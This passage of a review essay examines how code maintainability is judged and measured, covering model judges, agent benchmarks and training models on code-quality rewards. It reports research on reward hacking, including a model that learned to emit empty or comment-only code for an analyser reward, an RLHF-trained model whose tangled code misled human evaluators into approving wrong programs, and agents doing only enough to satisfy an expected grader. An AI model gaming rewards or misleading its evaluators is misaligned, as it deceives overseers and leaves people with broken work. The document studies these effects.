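√( nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) )

With r = 0.3, the limit is 0.99 for the 121 people behind the Buse ratings and 0.89 for the nine behind each Scalabrino rating. The average Buse rating is therefore a stable measure of what those people liked, and GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings mostly reflected something else.

Wang and Barr examine one Buse snippet in detail. Its three statements select a row in a table of programmes, fetch the programme and create a menu for it. People rated it 2.6 out of 5 on average, which put it in the bottom sixth of the collection. GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20. The model identified the one-letter variable name, the unexplained true-or-false values and the very long last line, but barely lowered the score for them.

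Wang and Barr count this as a failure of the model, and it did fail to predict what the raters would say. But the raters saw three statements without the rest of the program, and a maintainer who works with that table every day might find them clear. Nobody measured how well the raters understood the snippet or how long it would take to change.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much more reliable when someone had deliberately made code worse. Wang and Barr applied 13 changes, such as shortening names, removing comments and inserting unrelated code, to 100 Java and 100 Python classes. The model gave a lower score to 95.5% of the altered Java versions and 92.7% of the Python ones, but a judge that recognises such obvious damage may still rank ordinary code differently from people.

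### Do models approve the same refactorings?

Refactoring allows a more realistic comparison because the code should behave the same before and after. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) gave two models 146 pairs of Java methods from open-source projects. In 84 pairs, a developer had used Extract Method, which moves part of a method into a new one. In the other 62, a developer had used Rename Variable. The models had to choose which version was clearer and easier to maintain, or declare a tie.

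GPT-5 mini chose the refactored version in 91.8% of the pairs and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%. Amorim and colleagues report these figures as agreement with human reviewers. The figures look far better than the results from TRACE and CoReEval, but the study's design makes high agreement easy to achieve.

The researchers counted the refactored version as the human answer in all 146 pairs and always placed it second in the prompt, so a program that printed "code 2" every time would have scored 100%. The TRACE results suggest that they should have swapped the order, since GPT-5 mini failed to give a consistent verdict on 12% to 23% of pairs there, depending on the setting.

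The human reviewers also probably did not express a preference. The data set records whether two developers agreed that a refactoring was correct, and a correct refactoring can still make code worse. In one example from the paper, Llama preferred the refactored version because its formatting looked cleaner. Human reviewers objected to redundancy in that version, but under the study's scoring rule, Llama's choice counts as agreement with humans.

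The models also agreed with each other less than the paper suggests. It reports a kappa of 0.73, but the published counts give

(0.788 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) ≈ 0.09

The two models gave the same answer in 78.8% of the pairs, compared with the 76.6% expected by chance given how often each chose the refactored version. GPT-5 mini did not choose the refactored version in 12 pairs and Llama did not in 25, but only four pairs were common to both. If real flaws in some refactorings had caused these answers, we would expect more overlap.

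At least one model departed from the expected answer in 33 pairs, including 29% of the Extract Method pairs and 15% of the Rename Variable pairs. Amorim and colleagues attribute 13 of the 33 to missing context, for example when a new method depended on data elsewhere in the class. They attribute ten to a model drawing too broad a conclusion from the code, such as treating moved lines as deleted, and eight to a preference for tidy style or names.

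The models lacked context partly because the experiment showed them only the method before and after refactoring. A human reviewer who saw nothing else might miss the same dependencies. The study gives some reason to expect models to have more trouble with structural changes than with renaming, but it can't show how often a model would approve a refactoring that reviewers would reject.

### What agreement can prove

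He, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of model judges in software engineering in *From Code to Courtroom*. They consider evaluation by experienced developers ideal but slow and expensive, and hope that models will become reliable substitutes, which makes agreement with people the natural test of a model judge.

Whether agreement with developers is the right test of a model judge depends on what the judge is for. If a company wants to know which completion a developer will accept, or how readable developers find a piece of code, the developers' answer is correct by definition. But developers can only predict maintainability, and they can be wrong. The experts at Simula ranked the system that proved cheapest to change below two others.

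Imagine 100 pairs of programs for which later changes have revealed the more maintainable version. Developers had picked it in 70 of them. Three judges could then do as follows:

| Judge | Agrees with developers | Picks the more maintainable version |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the developers every time | 100 | 70 |
| Disagrees only where the developers were wrong | 70 | 100 |
| Disagrees only where the developers were right | 70 | 40 |

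The judge with perfect agreement repeats all 30 of the developers' mistakes. The other two have the same agreement rate, yet one is always right and the other is wrong more often than not. In general, if developers are right in a share q of pairs and a judge disagrees with them in a share d, the judge is right in a share

q − d + 2x

where x is the share of all pairs in which the judge disagrees and the developers are wrong. An agreement study measures d. It can't measure q or x, because it treats the developers' answer as correct.

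The more often a judge agrees with the developers, the less uncertain its accuracy is. If the developers were right on 70 of the 100 pairs and a judge agreed with them on 95, the judge would be right on between 65 and 75. High agreement shows that a judge is about as accurate as the developers, which is useful if they are accurate and the aim is cheap evaluation. It can't show that the judge is free of a bias they share, because they would also agree if both overvalued an unnecessary factory.

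When a model judge and developers disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show that the judge is right. Developers often know things about a project that a model can't see, and some of the disagreements in the refactoring study came from plain misreadings of the code. In others, such as the `stockSpan` pair, each side has a defensible reason. The judge and the developers are equally accurate on the pairs where they agree, so to find out which is more accurate overall, researchers would need to measure the effort of later changes on the pairs where they disagree.

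## Testing code by making it face later changes

Measuring the effort of later changes used to require hiring programmers, as Simula did, and few researchers could afford it. Coding agents have made it much cheaper. A researcher can have an agent write a program, ask for a change, and record whether the changed program works and what the work cost, without anyone having to judge which program looks better.

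### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it has to extend that program to meet new requirements. It can't see its earlier conversation, so it has to rely on the code alone, like a maintainer who has just taken over a project.

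One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. At first it has to find text patterns in Python files. At later checkpoints it has to handle JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, apply automatic fixes, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered its Python rules throughout the tool will have a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The agent has to choose the design itself, because the requirements describe only the tool's external behavior and the tests stay hidden.

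Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. They first give every function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16, and ten functions with four lines and a complexity of 2 each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160 and the small ones have 2 × 2 = 4 each, so erosion is 160/200, or 0.8. Splitting the large function into two with complexities of 8 and 9 reduces erosion to zero because neither new function exceeds the limit, although the program still makes the same decisions.

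Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other code in the program. This measure would probably miss `price_cut`, which repeats the discount rules in a different form.

Erosion increased over the course of a problem in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The first version used a standard library to read the command-line options. A handwritten loop later replaced it, with a similar pair of branches for each of seven options. This sketch shows the pattern for two invented ones:

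```python
if arg == "--depth":
    depth = args.pop(0)
elif arg.startswith("--depth="):
    depth = arg.split("=", 1)[1]
elif arg == "--name":
    name = args.pop(0)
elif arg.startswith("--name="):
    name = arg.split("=", 1)[1]
```

Each branch is easy to read. But if the program later has to reject empty values, someone will need to edit 14 branches or first move them into a helper function.

The table shows results for six of the 15 models. "All tests" includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so a mistake the agent never fixes makes every later checkpoint fail. "New tests" covers only the current checkpoint, and "core tests" covers only the behaviour that the current checkpoint's requirements spell out.

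| Model | All tests | New tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM 5.1 | 9.7% | 13.8% | 40.3% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

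GPT 5.5 did best, passing all tests at 29 of 196 checkpoints, and no agent got through a whole problem without a failure. These were leading models in spring 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Kadam re-tested thirteen current models on a set of benchmarks that includes SlopCodeBench and reports that maintainability improves as models become more capable.

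### Agents' code and maintained projects

Orlanski and colleagues computed the same metrics for 473 open-source Python repositories to see whether such decay is normal, sampling up to 30 commits from each. The repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Only 18 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Erosion varied little with popularity, averaging 0.33 for hobby projects and 0.37 for projects with over 10,000 GitHub stars.

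The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers based the 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the patterns are likely to catch agents' bad habits more often than people's. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem, and the agents' average was still twice as high as people's.

Per step, erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' programs as in the typical repository, and verbosity grew nearly seven times as fast. But the steps aren't equivalent, because each checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a young program, while the work between two sampled commits in a repository may be very small or very large. The difference in levels is therefore easier to interpret than the difference in growth rates.

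### Whether tidier programs were easier to extend

In the main runs, the prompt only told the agent to solve the problem. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed habits to avoid, such as wordy code and over-engineering, and another that required the agent to write a plan first. The table compares the plain prompt with the one that listed habits to avoid.

| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | All tests | New tests | Cost per checkpoint |
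|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 26.0% | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, habits to avoid | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 23.5% | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4, plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 23.5% | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4, habits to avoid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 25.5% | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5, plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 28.1% | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5, habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 24.0% | $1.68 |

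The instructions made the initial code much better. The abstract reports an improvement of up to a third, but the results section reports reductions of up to 62.3% in erosion and 34.8% in verbosity. The code still decayed at nearly the same rate, worsening by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4, when given the list of habits, finished with better code than it started with.

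A better start is still useful if the metrics reflect maintainability. GPT 5.5's average erosion was 28 points lower with the list of habits. At 1.3 points per checkpoint, the program would take more than 20 checkpoints to lose that advantage, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

But the same results give some reason to doubt the metrics. If eroded and wordy code is harder to extend, agents that write less of it should pass more of the later checkpoints or spend less on them. With the list of habits, GPT 5.5 passed all tests at 18 checkpoints instead of 29, and each checkpoint cost 11% more. GPT 5.4 passed the new tests slightly more often but cost 25% more. Comparing models doesn't support the metrics either, since Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.4 passed all tests equally often despite very different levels of erosion.

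This doesn't prove that erosion is harmless. An agent told to keep its code tidy does extra work at every checkpoint, which costs money and may distract it from the requirements. The figures for the plain prompt also come from each model's best run, which makes the other prompts look worse. A fairer test would have a fresh agent extend the programs written under each prompt, with the same plain instructions for all of them.

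The benchmark's other signs of poor design have a similar weakness. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubles between the start and end of a problem, and agents pass the core tests less often. But later requirements may be harder, and a longer program takes more time to read even if it is well designed.

### Having the same model change every program

*MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaintainBench, a benchmark that takes Python problems from five older benchmarks and changes what each program has to do. The new version may need an extra function, a different interface, another data structure or stricter error handling. Various systems write the original programs, and then the same model, such as GPT-4o-mini, tries to update them all. Differences in the results should therefore come mostly from the original code.

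Ideally, the researchers would add up the cost of a long series of changes to each program. They approximate this by the average cost of a single change:

estimated cost = (1/N) × the sum of the costs of N alternative first changes

This approach works with many programs, but it can't detect damage that builds up over several changes, as SlopCodeBench can.

The next table covers three of the five problem sets, and every original program was generated with GPT-4o-mini. AgentCoder and MapCoder are older pipelines in which several agents divide the work of getting a program right the first time. The first number is the Maintainability Index of the original program. The second is the share of changes for which at least one of five attempts passed the new tests.

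| How the original program was written | APPS | CodeContests | xCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly by the model | 63.3 / 35.5% | 57.8 / 24.2% | 56.1 / 23.4% |
| AgentCoder | 63.3 / 21.0% | 62.5 / 18.2% | 60.9 / 18.0% |
| MapCoder | 67.8 / 30.5% | 66.1 / 25.0% | 63.6 / 15.6% |
| MaintainCoder | 69.5 / 50.5% | 65.8 / 32.6% | 60.5 / 27.3% |

On xCodeEval, MapCoder's programs had the best index but the worst results after a change. AgentCoder's programs did worse than the model's own on all three sets, although their index was equal or higher. On CodeContests, however, MapCoder's programs had a higher index and very slightly better results.

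Wang and colleagues conclude that static metrics don't reflect maintenance effort, but their results don't all support this. With DeepSeek-V3, AgentCoder and MapCoder had both a lower index and worse results after a change than the model's direct answers in all six comparisons. Since the index matched the results with this model but was misleading with another, a team could not rely on it to choose between programs.

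### Did the design patterns help?

MaintainCoder is the researchers' own pipeline. Its agents analyse the requirements, choose a design pattern for each part of the program, draft and review a set of classes, then write the code and debug it. Its programs survived changes better than the model's direct answers on all three sets in the table. They also did better when the model was DeepSeek-V3, whose success rate on xCodeEval rose from 21.9% to 36.7%.

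It isn't clear that the patterns caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues ran MaintainCoder without its final debugging stage, and it scored below direct answers in three of six comparisons. On APPS with DeepSeek-V3, for example, the rate was 62.5% for the full pipeline, 59.5% for direct answers and 48.5% for the pipeline without debugging. They didn't report results for a version with debugging but without the patterns.

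Debugging may help simply because it makes the original programs correct more often. A program that is wrong to begin with will often still be wrong after a change, even if it is well designed. On the original xCodeEval problems, MaintainCoder raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 46% to 57%.

Another of the benchmark's measures, the size of the edits as a percentage of the original program, favours long programs. On APPS, the second model's edits amounted to 29.4% of the original program for MaintainCoder and 140% for GPT-4o-mini's direct answers, but they averaged 19.0 and 17.0 lines respectively. These figures imply that the original programs had roughly 65 and 12 lines, so the second model edited slightly more code in a program about five times as long. Wang and colleagues prefer the percentage because good restructuring can add lines, but a program can also get a low percentage because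 many of its lines never need to change.

### Replaying months of a project's history

Contest problems are much smaller than most software that people maintain. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 68 real Python projects. Each of its 100 tasks starts with an old version of a project, and the agent has to make it pass the tests of a later version. On average, the two versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart.

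One agent acts as the architect, reading the failing tests and writing up to five requirements. Another acts as the programmer and edits the code. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, so the programmer has to work with code it edited earlier.

After each round, the benchmark scores the project by the number of tests it passes, n. If the old version passed n₀ tests and the later version passes n\*, then

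a = (n − n₀) / (n\* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is lower

For a project that starts with 100 passing tests and should reach 150, passing 120 gives a score of 0.4. Breaking ten of the original tests and fixing nothing gives −0.1. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. When γ is 1, an agent that scores 0.6 in all three rounds and one that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 both average 0.6. When γ is 2, the steady agent still gets 0.6 but the improving one gets 0.77. Chen and colleagues intend this to reward agents that design for the long term, though it also rewards agents that just start slowly.

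They also counted regressions, changes that make a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing one. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Twelve of the models caused regressions more often in later rounds.

A regression is a real maintenance outcome, but it doesn't show whose code was at fault. In the first round, the agent edits code written by people, so a regression may be due to the agent's carelessness or to fragile human code. The rise in later rounds is also hard to interpret, because the architect's instructions favour requirements that fix the most tests, which leaves the harder problems for later. Chen and colleagues suggest this explanation.

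### Better on Pylint, worse on the Maintainability Index

Chen and colleagues also compared each model's finished code with what the projects' developers had written, for the tasks that the model solved. They used the Maintainability Index and Pylint, a static analyser that checks Python code for things like line length and naming. The code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code more often than worse on Pylint, but the code from all 20 scored worse more often than better on the Maintainability Index. They describe the models' code as "superficially clean but intrinsically complex".

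Both measures come from the text of the code, so they don't directly show that clean code was hard to maintain. A loss on the index doesn't mean that the next change took longer. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether agents with higher Pylint scores or lower index values caused more regressions afterwards, which would have connected appearance to an outcome.

The agents and the human developers also had different jobs. The programmer agent was instructed to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, while the developers had months to reorganise their code as well as add features. All the models changed fewer lines than the developers did. Chen and colleagues see the developers' extra lines as investment in better structure, but they didn't examine what those lines contained. An agent following an instruction to leave everything else alone could easily keep adding branches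 to existing functions, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with its command-line options, which makes the functions longer and lowers the index.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, found the reverse on the same index. They compared people's pre-2020 solutions to 200 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces with those of eleven models, each of which solved every problem 32 times. The human solutions had the lowest index in C and C++ and the second-lowest in Python. Improta and colleagues also found a higher index for models' functions than for human ones.

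Much of the conflict may come from the different kinds of code. A contest solution is short and stands alone, and its author has little reason to keep it tidy once it has passed, while developers who maintain a project for months have good reason to break up long functions. The index depends heavily on length, so it can score models higher in one setting and people higher in the other even if neither group writes more maintainable code.

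The formula matters too. Xu and colleagues give two versions of the index, one of which adds a bonus for comments:

bonus = 50 × sin √(2.4 × share of comments)

When comments make up a fifth of the code, this version of the Maintainability Index adds about 32 points, so a model could outscore a person just by adding comments. The index also conflicted with other metrics in the study. In Python, every model's code had higher cyclomatic complexity than the human code, which should count against it, yet all but one model had a better index score.

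Neither SWE-CI's comparison nor the one on Codeforces problems measures a maintenance outcome, because nobody made the same later change to both the models' code and the human code.

### Developers extending code written with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) had human developers make the later changes. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. About 95% of all participants were professionals.

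Extending code written with AI took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for code written without it, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the AI-assisted code could have taken about half as long to extend as the other code, or about a fifth longer.

AI assistance probably didn't double the time needed for this change, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate slowdown or speedup. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had only 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times were also imprecise. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

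The comparison leaves out people who gave up. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, only a third submitted a working solution. If difficult code made some of the others quit, the completion times would not show it. The two sets of solutions also came from different kinds of developer, because only people who liked working with AI used it in the first phase, and fewer of them were advanced Java programmers.

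The experiment also measured CodeHealth, a static score that is lower for files with code smells. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, the company that makes it. CodeHealth scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups after the second phase. The metric averages the quality of files and doesn't penalise a program for its size. As a result, one solution from the first phase had the second-highest score of that phase, 8.88 out of 10, even though its author had pushed the AI as far as possible and added 10,788 lines. The median for AI users was 123. About 90% of the code added in that solution was comments, tests and a large styling library.

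Participants used the tools of late 2024, mainly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none of them handed the whole task to an agent, so the result applies to code that a developer wrote with AI help. Code that an agent writes and nobody reads closely could be quite different to maintain. The study also tested only a single change of two or three hours, which can't show what happens after ten changes.

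### Reverted changes

Companies can look for such effects in their own records. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 to 44.3. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

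After merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within two weeks. He and colleagues regard these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

Over the same period, the share of the company's pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to cover about 84%. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a steady revert rate is less reassuring when fewer people read the code. A growing number of harmless changes can also hold the rate down while the number of bad changes increases.

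Another result may be more relevant to maintenance. When developers began using AI, their output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Old code may be harder for people and AI tools to extend. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the difference may have little to do with how well the code was designed.

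Programmers have no reason to revert code that is merely hard to change. If somebody added the student discount to `discount` but forgot to add it to `price_cut`, a programmer would probably correct the second function once customers complained, and the company would record another bug fix rather than a revert.

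## Training models on scores for code quality

The earlier sections covered scores given to existing code, written by people or models. Developers can also train a model on such scores, which makes whatever raises the score more common in the code the model writes next.

One widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same task, a scorer grades them, and the training program compares each score with the rest of the group:

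advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model judge gives four versions of the discount calculator 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, and the 8 goes to the version with an interface and a factory. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The training program then makes the model more likely to write the top answer and less likely to write the bottom one. If high-scoring answers to many tasks tend to contain factories, the model will write more factories.

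The score can come from tests, a static analyser, a model judge or a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, because asking a person to rate every answer would take too long. It can learn the raters' mistakes as well as their preferences.

### The argument that training could produce brittle code

The experiments with altered names and comments showed that scores respond to how code looks. A model can improve the look of its code without improving the design, for instance by explaining every line in a comment or wrapping a short function in a factory. Training favours the easiest way for the model to raise its score, and adding comments is easier than foreseeing what changes a project will need. A model trained on such scores should therefore learn to make its code look better, whether or not the design improves.

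The argument so far implies only that training on these scores wastes effort. A model that learned to choose better names would make its code look cleaner and probably make it easier to maintain. Training makes code brittle only if the polish gets in the way of later changes, as an outdated comment or an unnecessary layer can. The outcome depends on how much harm the polish does and how much the score also rewards good design.

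### A numerical model

Let M be substance, the design decisions that make code easier to change, and let C be polish, everything else that the judge rewards. Suppose the judge gives polish twice as much weight:

score = 0.5M + C

Suppose also that M and C vary independently among the model's answers, each with a normal distribution, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives

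gain in M = 1.77 × 0.5 / 1.12 = 0.79

gain in C = 1.77 × 1 / 1.12 = 1.58

A judge that scored only substance would have produced a gain of 1.77 units of substance. This one produces a gain of 0.79 units, along with 1.58 units of polish. If each unit of polish reduces maintainability by h units, the overall change in maintainability is 0.79 − 1.58h, which is negative when h is greater than 0.5.

| Number of answers to choose from | h = 0 | h = 0.25 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.75 |
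|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.46 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 16 | +0.79 | +0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 64 | +1.05 | +0.52 | 0 | −0.52 |

Drawing more answers magnifies the result in either direction but doesn't change the threshold.

The model also gives a reason to doubt the argument, because selection does net harm here only if the judge's scores correlate negatively with maintainability across the answers it scores. If the correlation is even slightly positive, a poor judge will still choose code that is a little more maintainable than average.

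Training could do worse than this calculation suggests. The polish of a model's code may vary more than its substance. If the standard deviation of C were 2 instead of 1, the threshold for h would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. Training also repeats the selection many times, each time on a model that the previous rounds have changed. A program may become easier to extend with its first interface but harder with its fifth, so h could be negative when training begins and positive by the end, which a correlation measured before training wouldn't show.

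### What a correctness test or length control would change

Suppose the developer discards every answer that fails its tests, and half of the answers pass. If passing is independent of M and C, choosing among 16 answers becomes roughly choosing among eight. Substance then rises by about 0.64 and polish by 1.27, and the threshold for h is still 0.5. Working code that is risky to change, such as the duplicate discount function `price_cut`, can still pass the tests. Testing would help more if well-designed programs were also more likely to pass.

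Length control targets one kind of polish. Suppose half of the variance in C comes from length and the developer removes that part from the score. Best-of-16 selection then raises substance and the remaining polish by 1.02 each, and it does net harm only if h exceeds 1. This assumes that length is unrelated to substance. If the extra lines handle errors that a shorter program ignores, length control will remove some of the reward for good design.

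Length is a known problem in training for general chat. Kadam cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. The training method can itself favour length. The standard form of GRPO averages over the tokens (short pieces of text) in each answer, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalised 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues, whom Kadam also cites, found that this bias lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones.

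None of the code-training studies that Kadam reviewed controlled for length, so a higher readability score after training could partly reflect a change in program length. Rewards from static analysers tend to favour shorter programs, which have fewer places to break a rule, while a judge biased towards long answers has the opposite effect.

### When the analyser's score is the whole reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, ran into this problem while developing a training method called REAL. In early experiments, they rewarded a model only when their analyser found no faults in its code. The model learned to produce empty code or only comments.

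REAL therefore adds a reward for passing tests:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing wrong and 0 otherwise. The parameter α sets the balance, and a program that doesn't run gets −1. For maintainability, the analyser is MyPy, which checks types in Python code. For example, it reports a function that doesn't declare its return type or that tries to divide text by a number.

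Yao and colleagues then compared the rewards on 519 programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems the smallest and largest models solved.

| Model and reward | Passed all tests | Passed MyPy | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, before training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
| Both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
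| 7 billion parameters, before training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Both | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

The small model reached an almost perfect quality score but lost most of its working code. The larger model lost only 2.5 points on the tests, perhaps because it could already add type declarations easily and had less to gain from leaving code out. Rewarding only the quality score can therefore ruin a model's ability to write working code, but it doesn't always.

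Both models passed at least as many tests when trained on the combined reward as when trained on tests alone. This is good evidence that the test reward prevents empty answers, but weaker evidence about maintainability, because Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same checker they used in the reward. Type declarations can make later changes safer, since MyPy flags edits that pass the wrong kind of value. But a program can pass MyPy and still repeat the same discount rules in three places.

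Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, checked their results with people as well. They built an analyser that looks for complexity, dead code, missing documentation, security faults and other problems. It adds up its findings with heavier weights for more serious ones and converts the total W into a score of 1/(1 + W). They trained three small models on 200 Python problems with this reward:

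reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

Adding the quality term to training raised Qwen 2.5 3B's quality score from 0.77 to 0.88 and the share of tests passed from 57% to 69%. Human evaluators saw pairs of answers in random order without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

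So training on an analyser's score can produce code that people also prefer, which is evidence against the idea that such rewards only raise the score. But the evaluators only picked the snippet they thought was higher quality, so the result still rests on their judgement. The following sketch shortens one of the paper's examples, a function that adds up the items at Fibonacci positions in a list. The helper `fibonacci_below` was added to keep the sketch short.

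```python
# Trained without the quality reward
def total(data):
    result = 0
    for i in fibonacci_below(len(data)):
        try:
            result += data[i]
        except IndexError:
            continue
    return result

# Trained with it
def total(data: list[int]) -> int:
    if not data:
        return 0
    return sum(data[i] for i in fibonacci_below(len(data)))
```

The second version is tidier, and it drops a safeguard against an error that can't occur. It also adds a check for an empty list, which is unnecessary because the last line already returns 0 in that case. Both versions would be about equally easy to change.

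The third model, OLMo 2 1B, improved on quality, but the share of tests it passed fell from 31% to 22%. Robeyns and Aitchison's formula makes such a loss possible. A program that fails every test but has no findings scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has a single medium-severity finding, which counts as 2.5, scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. Under a strict correctness gate, the first program would score zero.

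### Training on a stand-in for human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns to satisfy human evaluators. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

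Ten students then judged programs from before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the trained model's programs, but those programs were hardly more often correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, although the students spent slightly longer on them (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540).

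The trained model fooled people with tangled code rather than code that looked clean. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity than those from before training. In one example, the original model's program put the main check in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program had nested loops and conditions and no helper functions. It passed every test that the evaluators wrote, but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original. Wen and colleagues think the tangled code led people to rely on their own tests, which were the kind the model had learned to pass.

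The polish argument predicts a different failure. The reward depended only on two test results, so it did not encourage the model to keep its code readable. The experiment supports the more general claim that optimising a stand-in for approval can raise approval without improving the work. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, its programs were correct more often and its mistakes misled people far less often. The experiment can't show what a reward for readable-looking code would do, and the researchers did not ask the students whether the programs would be easy to change.

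In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, a researcher writing as yuqianfu describes a milder version of the same behaviour. The agents in this account do just enough work to satisfy the grader they seem to expect, without tampering with tests or hard-coding expected results. Monitoring for obvious cheating wouldn't catch this.

### An analyser loop and a combined reward

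Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation compared ways of improving code, giving each the same number of model calls. In the analyser loop, three static analysers check a program, and the model revises the program after receiving up to three of their findings. The loop keeps the revision only if it passes the public tests and has fewer findings. Best-of-n selection uses the same analysers only to choose among finished programs that pass the public tests. Both methods change the output without changing the model.

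Kadam also trained two Gemma models with GRPO, rewarding code that passed its tests and had no findings. As with best-of-n, Kadam sampled four answers from each model and kept the best one. The first number in the table is maintainability issues per thousand lines of code. The second is a score from 1 to 5 from Claude Opus 5.5, which judged the code with a control for length.

| Method | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
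|---|---|---|---|---|
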